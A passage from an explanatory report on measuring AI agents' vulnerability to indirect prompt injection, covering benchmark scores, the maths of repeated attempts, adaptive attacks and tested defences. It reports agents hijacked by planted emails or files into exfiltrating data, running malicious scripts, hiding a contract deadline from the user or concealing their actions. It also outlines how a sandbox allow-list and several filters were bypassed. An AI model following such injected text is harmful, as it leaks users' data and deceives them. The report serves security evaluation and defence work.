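Repeated attempts matter less if the model has no randomness. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo at temperature zero, so chance affects the comparison less. But if the email assistant runs at a higher temperature, its developer should test it at that temperature too, because an injection that fails at zero may sometimes succeed in the product.

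### The model alone or the whole product

The safeguards around a model can change its score more than anything discussed so far. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, reported that attacks in the browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In July, Anthropic published a rate of 0.08% for the same model (one success in 1,290 attempts) with "auto mode" on, which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. The rate without safeguards was still 31.5%, so the difference between 0.5% and 0.08% presumably comes from the safeguards, and the label "with safeguards" doesn't fully describe a configuration unless it specifies which ones were used.

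The relevant figure depends on what a customer is buying. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, the product it used for this test, always runs with probes, so the 31.5% does not apply to any customer using it. A company that buys access to the model alone to build its own email assistant should start from the figure without safeguards, unless it can get the same filters or build equivalent ones.

A setting unrelated to security can change benchmark results. Turning off extended thinking lowered the browser rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards from 31.5% to 17.8%. In the coding test, it raised the rate from 7.03% to 17.44%, so one result would not have predicted the other.

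### Recent scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%. Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, as the company published a card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

In Anthropic's July results on the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts and 0.2% on a single attempt. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, and the smaller Terra and Luna models scored 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

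The two companies thus give different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% and 27.0%, on what looks like the same test, probably mainly because the attacks differed. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810 from the first two quarters. The model may also have differed. Anthropic tested Sol through its public service, which may have included extra safeguards, and OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models can come from later versions. Neither company has published a breakdown showing how much each difference contributed.

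We therefore can't conclude from Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% that Opus 5 is four times as robust. Rescaling the rates would not help, because the newer attacks that worked on Sol might not work on Astra. Sol still allows a rough comparison, because it was tested on both sets of attacks. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's on the other, even though OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled and Anthropic tested Opus 5 without any. This makes it more likely that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but a proper comparison would run both on the same attacks.

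The ranking of a single company's models also changes from one test to another. The following table shows Anthropic's results for four of its models, all with extended thinking and without added safeguards. The Gray Swan column gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and the other columns give the share of attempts that succeeded. The attackers differ between columns, so models can be compared only within a column.

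| Model | Gray Swan | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 has the worst Gray Swan score and the best browser score. Mythos 5 does well on every test except the browser one, where it is almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Choosing Mythos 5 for a browsing agent because of its Gray Swan score would be a mistake, at least if the agent ran without safeguards.

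OpenAI's models show a similar reversal. Luna was the most robust of three models in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, but by far the least robust on the Gray Swan benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, 2.94% of injections succeeded against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol.

### What the developers disclose

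Anthropic publishes the most detail. It reports attack success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards, and separately for coding, computer use and browsing. These figures show, for example, that The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* depends on auto mode. None of the attacks in the browser test succeeded with auto mode on, but attacks got through in 11 of 129 scenarios without it. Anthropic's comparisons with rivals deserve more caution, since it ran them itself and could not control what safeguards the rivals' services applied.

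OpenAI reports the Gray Swan result as one total for coding, computer use and tool use. It also reports an internal test of indirect injection, in which Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% against Sol. VentureBeat had pointed out that an outside test of GPT-5.2 found jailbreak success rising from 4.3% to 78.5% over multi-turn conversations, and that OpenAI's own card had no equivalent figures. The Astra card improves on that disclosure by plotting how jailbreak resistance falls as the attacker gets more attempts.

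Google disclosed less about Gemini 3 in the same comparison. It published no absolute attack success rates for prompt injection, so a customer can learn that a model has improved but not how often attacks still work. Meta tested a separate set of guardrails, LlamaFirewall, on AgentDojo and reported that they reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat objects that this measures the guardrails on a public benchmark, not a model in a setting that a security team would recognise. That is true, but outsiders can at least try to reproduce the figure, which is harder with Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal tests.

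A customer would also want to know whether a model that resisted an injection went on to finish its task or simply stopped. Readers cannot tell this from the Gray Swan scores that Anthropic and OpenAI report, because neither company gives a utility figure alongside its score.

### What benchmarks are good for

If the email assistant's developer is choosing between two models, they will learn more about the difference by running both through the AgentDojo workspace under the same conditions than by spending two afternoons improvising attacks.

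Benchmarks are also good at catching regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. If the developer rewrites the system prompt, reruns the 240 workspace cases and finds 12 successful attacks where there used to be one, something has gone wrong, whether or not the cases resemble real attacks. OpenAI retests new models on jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds for the same purpose. A benchmark that measures utility can also expose a defence that stops attacks by preventing the application from doing its work.

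### How benchmarks lose their value

A benchmark stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. Anthropic has retired Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming benchmark because several releases scored at or near the maximum, and says that its models have saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection. OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests, and Astra has reached 99.99% on a third, which covers direct injection. Attackers still devise new attacks, but models now resist the fixed ones in these benchmarks so easily that the scores can no longer separate a slightly better model from a much better one.

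Training on known attacks makes this happen faster. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train its models and to test them internally. Between Sol and Astra, the attack success rate on the internal test of indirect injection fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, whose attacks came from people, the rate fell about threefold. Part of this gap arises because the Gray Swan figure allows 15 attempts, so a weak scenario can stay breakable even when each attempt is much less likely to succeed. But the gap is also consistent with the model having learned to resist GPT-Red's typical attacks better than injection in general.

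Developers can guard against this by keeping some attacks out of training. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks were generated by an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Anthropic says that its models never see the 129 browser environments during training. Such precautions work best when outsiders can verify them, but so far readers mostly have to rely on the developer's own account.

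Missing goals are harder to fix, because the score doesn't show them. The Gray Swan scenarios cover leaks, destruction, system compromise and payments. They don't cover an email that makes the assistant give its user a false summary of a contract, so this attack could succeed every time and the model would still score 0%. The AgentDojo workspace has six attacker goals, and an assistant that resists all six may fail on a seventh that the benchmark's designers did not think of. AgentDojo accepts new tasks and attacks, so the developer of the email assistant can add the missing goal, but someone must first work out what an attacker would want from that assistant.

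## Why one successful attack can outweigh a good average

A benchmark average treats all attacks alike. Each one runs the same number of times, and each success adds the same amount to the score. Real attackers don't spread their efforts evenly. Someone who finds the one email that works can send it to every user of the assistant, and if it steals a company's contracts, the company gains nothing from the 99 other emails that failed. The argument against relying on the average has five premises:

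1. Attackers choose their inputs.
2. They can try again after a failure.
3. They can reuse an attack that worked.
4. They need only one success.
5. Some successful attacks cost the victim far more than others.

If all five hold, an application can have a low average attack success rate and still be likely to suffer a severe loss. A formula for the expected loss shows why:

expected loss = *n*₁*p*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂*c*₂ + …

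The total expected harm is the sum of *n* × *p* × *c* over all attacks, where *n* is the number of times attackers send an attack, *p* is the chance that it works, and *c* is the harm a success causes. The benchmark average predicts this total only if *n* and *c* are the same for every attack or vary in ways unrelated to *p*. Attackers who can choose will send the attacks with the highest *p* more often.

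### When the premises hold

Attackers who write for a particular product choose inputs to exploit it, and better-prepared attackers choose better ones. In the coding test in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. A version of Shade trained for longer, on more diverse attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. (In these tests, a filter against cyberattacks diverted some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which probably explains why 2.68% is higher than July's 0.56%.) Text that nobody aimed at the application, such as an injection written for a different chatbot and left on a web page, was not chosen to exploit it.

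An attacker can easily try again by email, since sending another message takes almost no effort. They may not even need to send one if the assistant searches old mail, because a planted email has another chance to work each time the assistant opens it. But a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV may get only one attempt per vacancy, and a user may become suspicious of a supplier who writes 100 times in a week.

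Reusing an attack works best against a product with many identical copies. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. It says this compromises every agent that summarises the email, but that is true only if the injection works every time. An attack may also work in other settings. Attacks that CAISI and British testers wrote for AgentDojo's simulated office also worked in its other three environments. Reuse ends when the developer blocks the attack, and a developer who runs the product on its own servers can do that for all users at once.

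A single success is enough when the damage is irreversible, as with a leaked contract. Other attacks must succeed repeatedly, for example to bias a long series of product recommendations. Some attacks also require several steps. If each of four steps works half the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works about 6% of the time. However, a partial success can still be disastrous. One of CAISI's injection tasks was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and then demand a ransom. An agent that sent the files but deleted nothing would have failed the task, yet the attacker would have the files.

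The ransom task, which involved mass theft of files, was one of five that CAISI compared. The others were to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, download and run a malicious script, send someone a login code, and send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. The ransom task rarely succeeded, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because it does so much more damage than a harmless email. The malicious script combined a high success rate with serious consequences.

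A hypothetical example shows how an average can mislead. Suppose the harmless email succeeds 90% of the time and costs the victim $10, while the theft succeeds 2% of the time and costs $1 million. The average success rate is 46%, and the expected loss per attempt is $9 for the email and $20,000 for the theft. If the developer halves the email's success rate, the average falls to 23.5%, but the combined expected loss falls by only $4.50, from $20,009.

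### The chance of at least one success

When the first success does all the damage, the important quantity is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is everything else:

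1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. An attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after roughly 0.69/*p* attempts, which is about 69 when *p* is 1% and about 693 when it is 0.1%. A defence that cuts the success rate tenfold therefore forces the attacker to send about ten times as many emails for the same chance. This is a serious obstacle for someone who must write each email by hand and avoid suspicion, but it barely hinders a program sending emails to an unmonitored inbox.

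The formula requires the attempts to be independent and to share a single *p*. CAISI's experiment shows the problem with applying it to an average. Across five injection tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and rose to 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack.

On average, a fifth of the attacks still failed in all 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%.

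The most likely explanation is that some tasks were much harder than others. CAISI reports that some tasks succeeded well over 57% of the time and others much less often. The rates in the following table are invented, but they produce nearly the same averages.

| Injection task | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 100% |
| Second | 94% | 100% |
| Third | 90% | 100% |
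| Fourth | 4% | 64% |
| Fifth | 2% | 40% |
| Average | 57% | 81% |

Extra attempts add little on the three easy tasks, which succeed almost at once. They help a great deal on the two hard tasks, but those still don't reach 100%. The formula therefore gives too high an answer whenever it is given the average of several different rates, because quick success on the easy tasks cannot make up for the remaining failures on the hard ones.

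Other success rates would also fit the averages. If attacks succeeded 71% of the time on each of four tasks and never on the fifth, the averages would be 57% and 80%. Even a persistent attacker would then have no chance of achieving the hardest goal, compared with 40% in the table. If that goal is to steal all the user's files, this difference matters more than the averages, so testers need to publish the results for each task.

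Attempts at a single goal can also be correlated. Suppose that a filter recognises half of all injections and always blocks them, while the other half always work. An injection picked at random has a 50% chance of success, whether the attacker sends it once or 25 times, so the formula overestimates the risk from repeated attempts. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may write a tenth email that is much better than the first.

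### Two applications with the same score

A benchmark runs 1,000 attacks, once each, against two hypothetical email assistants, A and B. Both have an attack success rate of 1%. Every attack has a 1% chance of working against assistant A each time it runs. Assistant B always fails on the same ten attacks and never on the other 990.

| Attacker's approach | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
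| Picks one attack blindly and tries it 100 times on one target | 63% chance of a breach | 1% |
| Picks 100 different attacks blindly and tries each once on one target | 63% | 65% |
| Finds an attack that works on a private copy, then sends it once to each of 10,000 users | About 100 breaches | 10,000 breaches |

If an attacker targets one user and keeps sending the same email, assistant A is the worse choice, because each repetition is another chance to succeed. The two assistants are about equally vulnerable if the attacker varies the emails. When the attacker targets 10,000 users, assistant B is a hundred times worse.

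This last difference exists only because the attacker can practise. Someone who picked one of the 1,000 attacks at random and sent it to all 10,000 users would cause 100 breaches on average against either assistant. Against B, that average combines a 99% chance of no breaches with a 1% chance of 10,000. Practising on a private copy of B lets the attacker find one of the ten attacks that always work. Practising on A doesn't help, because an attack that succeeds once is no more likely than the others to succeed again.

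Testers can tell the two assistants apart by rerunning just the ten or so attacks that succeeded. All ten will work again on B, but there is about a 90% chance that none of ten will work again on A.

Real applications fall between the two. The random choice of tokens produces failures like A's, while a gap in a filter or in the model's training produces failures more like B's. In the computer-use test that Anthropic ran on Opus 5 in July, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successful attempts were in one scenario, which therefore had a success rate of about 7.5%. If every scenario had had a rate of 0.54%, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one success. A developer who learned only the average might look for a small weakness throughout the product, when most of the problem was in one place.

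### Success rates over repeated attempts

Several published results show how success rates rise with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a model that was state of the art in late 2025. A strong attack from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The following table compares these and other results with the formula's predictions based on the single-attempt rate.

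| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% within 200 | Almost 100% |
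| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan IPI | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan IPI | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | 1.5% |

The coding result comes from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, the computer-use results from its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, and the last two rows from the Fable 5.1 card. The tests differ, so the table does not measure progress from one model to the next.

The formula is fairly accurate for 10 or 15 attempts but badly wrong for 100 or 200. Each early attempt has a reasonable chance of adding a success because most goals haven't been achieved yet, but once the easy goals are achieved, only the hard ones remain. The success rate on one attempt therefore can't replace a test with many attempts. Rounding also matters when rates are this low. The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would put the prediction between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

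The 63% is not comparable with the February card's figure for Opus 4.5, which is 16.5% within 100 attempts for indirect injections without extended thinking. Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected the benchmark's grading after the 63% was published. The 63% may also include direct injections and jailbreaks, because Anthropic originally published one chart for indirect injections and another that added those attacks, and The Decoder does not specify which one it used.

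Fable 5.1's results are much better in absolute terms. In the September version of the Gray Swan test, which had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. For most of the other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. But Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average over different types of agent. Attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The email assistant calls tools, so the 0.0% is the most relevant figure. If its developer later lets it control the user's screen, the 4.1% becomes a better guide than the average.

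Opus 4.6 differed even more between settings. Shade broke most of its computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts, but never succeeded at coding.

### Demonstrations and real harm

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a single injection can steal data from a real product. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An indirect injection could extract a user's data without the user doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Security researchers demonstrated the attack, Microsoft fixed the flaw, and no customer is known to have lost data through it.

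Researchers at PromptArmor demonstrated another such attack in early 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. VentureBeat describes the steps. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential documents. The attacker gets a file into that folder, disguised as a "skill", a document of instructions for a task. A hidden injection in the file then makes the model upload the user's documents. Cowork's sandbox restricts which internet addresses it can reach but allowed Anthropic's own, and the attack sent the documents out through that address. It worked on both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

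The Cowork attack needed only one planted file, and the agent did not ask the user to approve the upload. But both the model and the sandbox had to fail. The model followed the injected instructions, and the sandbox's list of permitted addresses included one that an attacker could use to receive files. An attack success rate for the model alone would have measured only the first failure.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which the firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could, without injecting any text, make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome waited for the user to click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was real, so another extension could fake one with six lines of code. If the user had switched on a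 mode called "Act without asking", Claude for Chrome read the data silently.

The fake click resembles the failures of assistant B more than those of assistant A. The flaw was in ordinary software, so an attack would not have depended on which tokens the model happened to choose, and an attacker could have used the same six lines against anyone with both extensions installed. This was a demonstration rather than a known theft, and the main obstacle to a real attack would have been getting a malicious extension onto the victim's computer.

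There is less evidence of real harm. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against agents, which suggests that they expect to profit from it. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This implies that some attacks have been expensive, but an average doesn't show how many there were or whether a few huge losses account for most of the total. The demonstrations prove that a single injection can be sufficient, but not how often criminals succeed.

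### Objections

Some breaches are trivial. Anthropic manually checked the successful browser attacks on its models in September and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. A developer who treated each of these as a catastrophe would waste effort that could go into protecting files and payments. This is a reason to report severity along with success rates, even when the average is reassuring, because a 1% rate made up entirely of harmless emails is much better than one made up of stolen files.

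A more serious objection is that real attackers don't get unlimited attempts. Anthropic calls the threat model behind its Shade tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker trains on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. Outside a test, attackers usually don't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and each attempt increases the risk that someone notices.

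Detection can make a large difference. Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and a probability *d* of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker for good. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

*p* / (*p* + *d*)

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 9%, the attacker's overall chance of success is 10%, even if they are willing to try forever. Without detection, it would approach 100%. Catching failed attempts can therefore help a lot even when the developer can't make the model more resistant. A rate limit also helps by capping *k*. If the assistant opens at most five emails a day from unknown senders, an attacker with a 1% chance per email needs about two weeks to reach a 50% chance of success, which gives the developer time to react.

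These defences have gaps. Nobody at the victim's company can detect an attacker who practises on a private copy, so the first email to arrive may already work. If the attacker sends it to 10,000 users at once, blocking the sender after the first alarm may come too late for most of them. Detection also shouldn't depend on users. VentureBeat reports that Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argued after reviewing Cowork that it is unfair to expect non-programmers to watch for suspicious behaviour. In the earlier example of a stolen contract, the user would have seen nothing wrong.

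Averages predict losses from untargeted attacks quite well. If an email provider's customers receive a million stale injections a year, and a representative sample of them succeeds 0.01% of the time, the provider should expect about 100 successes. Correlation between the successes doesn't change this expected number, because the probabilities of separate events add up even when the events are related, but it does affect how far the actual number may be from 100. An insurer with many unrelated customers might be content with the expected number, but a company that would go bankrupt after one mass breach also needs to know how likely such a breach is.

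The five premises support setting the tolerable failure rate according to the number of attempts and the harm a successful attack would do. They don't require rejecting every imperfect application. No software is free of failures, and if one possible success were enough to condemn an application, nobody could use a web browser. Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance per year of losing its files, and expects 1,000 independent attempts in that time. Each attempt may then succeed with a probability of at most about 0.001%, which is a thousand times lower than the 1% that looked respectable on the benchmark of 1,000 attacks.

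### Which measure to use

The average is the right measure when the attacks in the test resemble the ones that will arrive, nobody is choosing attacks for this particular application, and each successful attack does about the same small amount of harm. A program that only summarises newsletters for one person comes close to meeting these conditions. If an injection puts an advertisement in one summary in 500, the average describes the problem almost completely. The average also works for catching regressions, as long as the developer checks serious attacker goals separately.

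When thousands of companies use the same configuration of an email assistant that can open contracts and send mail, an attacker can buy a copy, find the attack that works most reliably, and use it against the customers with the most valuable files. The average is therefore the wrong basis for deciding whether to release the assistant. The developer should instead estimate, for each severe goal separately, how likely the best available attack is to succeed within the number of attempts an attacker could make before someone stops them. The developer should also estimate how many customers the same attack could reach, because a 1% chance of losing every customer's files calls for a different decision than a 1% chance of losing one customer's files.

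## Testing against attackers who adapt

Estimating how well the best available attack would work requires searching for that attack. Suppose the email assistant's developer adds a filter and reruns last year's attacks. If they all fail, the developer has learned only that the filter stops attacks written without knowledge of it. A real attacker can find out about the filter and write a different attack. Testing with adaptive attacks, which target the specific system and its defences, often gives a very different result.

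### Why the tester should know the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers still follow this principle because designs are hard to keep secret when employees change jobs and customers take products apart. A leaked design may also take years to replace, whereas a company can replace a leaked key in minutes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies the principle to agents by assuming that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

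Researchers learned the same lesson from a decade of failed defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how many researchers published defences against this, which others regularly broke with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Training a classifier on attacks that a program kept optimising against it throughout the training did give meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack used.

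Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake. Most teams tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises the attack after seeing how earlier versions fared. An attacker can be one without the other (someone who reads about the assistant's filter and then sends a single email is only defense-adaptive), but a demanding test allows both.

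### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model:

- With full access (white-box), the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal activity and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output.
- With access to output scores, the attacker can send inputs and see how probable the model considered each possible token.
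- With access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the text or tool calls that the model produces.

Anyone can get full access to a model whose developer has published the weights. A customer of a commercial service usually sees only outputs.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence and, separately, about the victim's situation. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows each defence's prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights. An attacker may or may not know what the user will ask the assistant to do on the day it opens the email.

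A company testing its own model can give its testers more information than outsiders have. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that sees the browser agent's private reasoning after each trial. OpenAI hopes this will help it find attacks before outsiders do. The automated attacker found, for example, an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

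More access to a model doesn't always produce a stronger attack in practice. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared an attack that uses gradients with a search that uses only outputs. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the gradient attack succeeded 24.1% of the time and the search 45.2%. The gradient attack was unstable with any reasonable amount of compute. A developer who reports that a defence survived a white-box attack may therefore have tested it against a weaker attack than someone with no special access would choose.

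### The loop behind most adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each came to success, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next batch. Against the email assistant, a program might write several emails, run the assistant on each, and keep the one that got the assistant to open the target file, even if the assistant didn't send it. The program would then base the next batch on that email.

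They used four forms of this loop:

- **Gradients.** The program calculates which tokens to swap to make the desired output more likely. This is slow for text. One well-known version makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes attacks and gets a reward for those that score well, and training adjusts its weights to produce more like them. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each example.
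- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. The limit was 800 queries to the target per task.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, watching the agent's actions as they revised their attacks.

### Twelve defences

The researchers chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection and attacked each with whichever methods seemed most likely to work. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

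| Type of defence | Defences tested | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text or markers remind the model what to obey | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The model learns from examples of attacks | 100%, every case tried, and 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
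| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden test reveals whether the text has hijacked the model | Every case tried for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, but the search raised the rates above 95%. Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, and repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this.

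Not every model showed the rise from about 1% to above 95%. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks already succeeded 28% of the time, and the search raised this to 99%. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks never worked, and the search reached 47% with Spotlighting, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 75% with no defence. The drop from 75% to 47% suggests that Spotlighting may have helped this one model, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the search ran only once per task and its results vary a lot between runs.

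MELON's security depended partly on attackers not knowing how it worked. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as the result of injected text. Without a description of MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on one model. With a description, it quickly found injections that had no harmful effect when the task was to summarise, and its success rate rose to 95%.

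The filters also made the agents less useful. Protect AI's detector cut the utility of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%, so an email assistant using it would fail most ordinary requests and remain easy to attack. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having as one layer of defense because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

In 2025, people were still better attackers than programs. In the 29 scenarios tried by both, the human participants collectively succeeded in all 29, and the automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search.

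The study left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their design would block the attacks in most of the chosen tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that defences enforced outside the model have not yet faced independent adaptive testing on a similar scale. In the paper's small test of one such defence, Progent, an attack tailored to it did no better than the standard ones. The test used a single attack template and a weak model, so stronger attacks might still succeed.

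### A test on tasks the attackers had not seen

An attack email tuned to one particular request may work only for that request. CAISI and British testers checked for this in their experiment on the October 2024 Claude model. They developed new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, then measured success on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time.

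Neither figure applies to a current product, but both measurements used the same agent and the same type of task, so the sevenfold difference came from the attacks. A developer who had tested the agent only against known attacks would have thought it much safer than it was.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an earlier round of the Gray Swan competition than the one behind the benchmark scores above. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would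 miss the deadline.

Participants breached every model. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks because participants had unusual advantages. They could see the whole conversation before writing the injection, they knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked providers to switch off their filters. Most models also ran without extended thinking. For these reasons, the same people would probably succeed less often in real conditions. But the reported success rate is an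 average that includes beginners and first drafts, so a more skilled attacker can exceed it, as an automated one later did on similar scenarios.

### How attacks transfer between models

After the competition, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each against all 13 models and two others. Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL, an open model.

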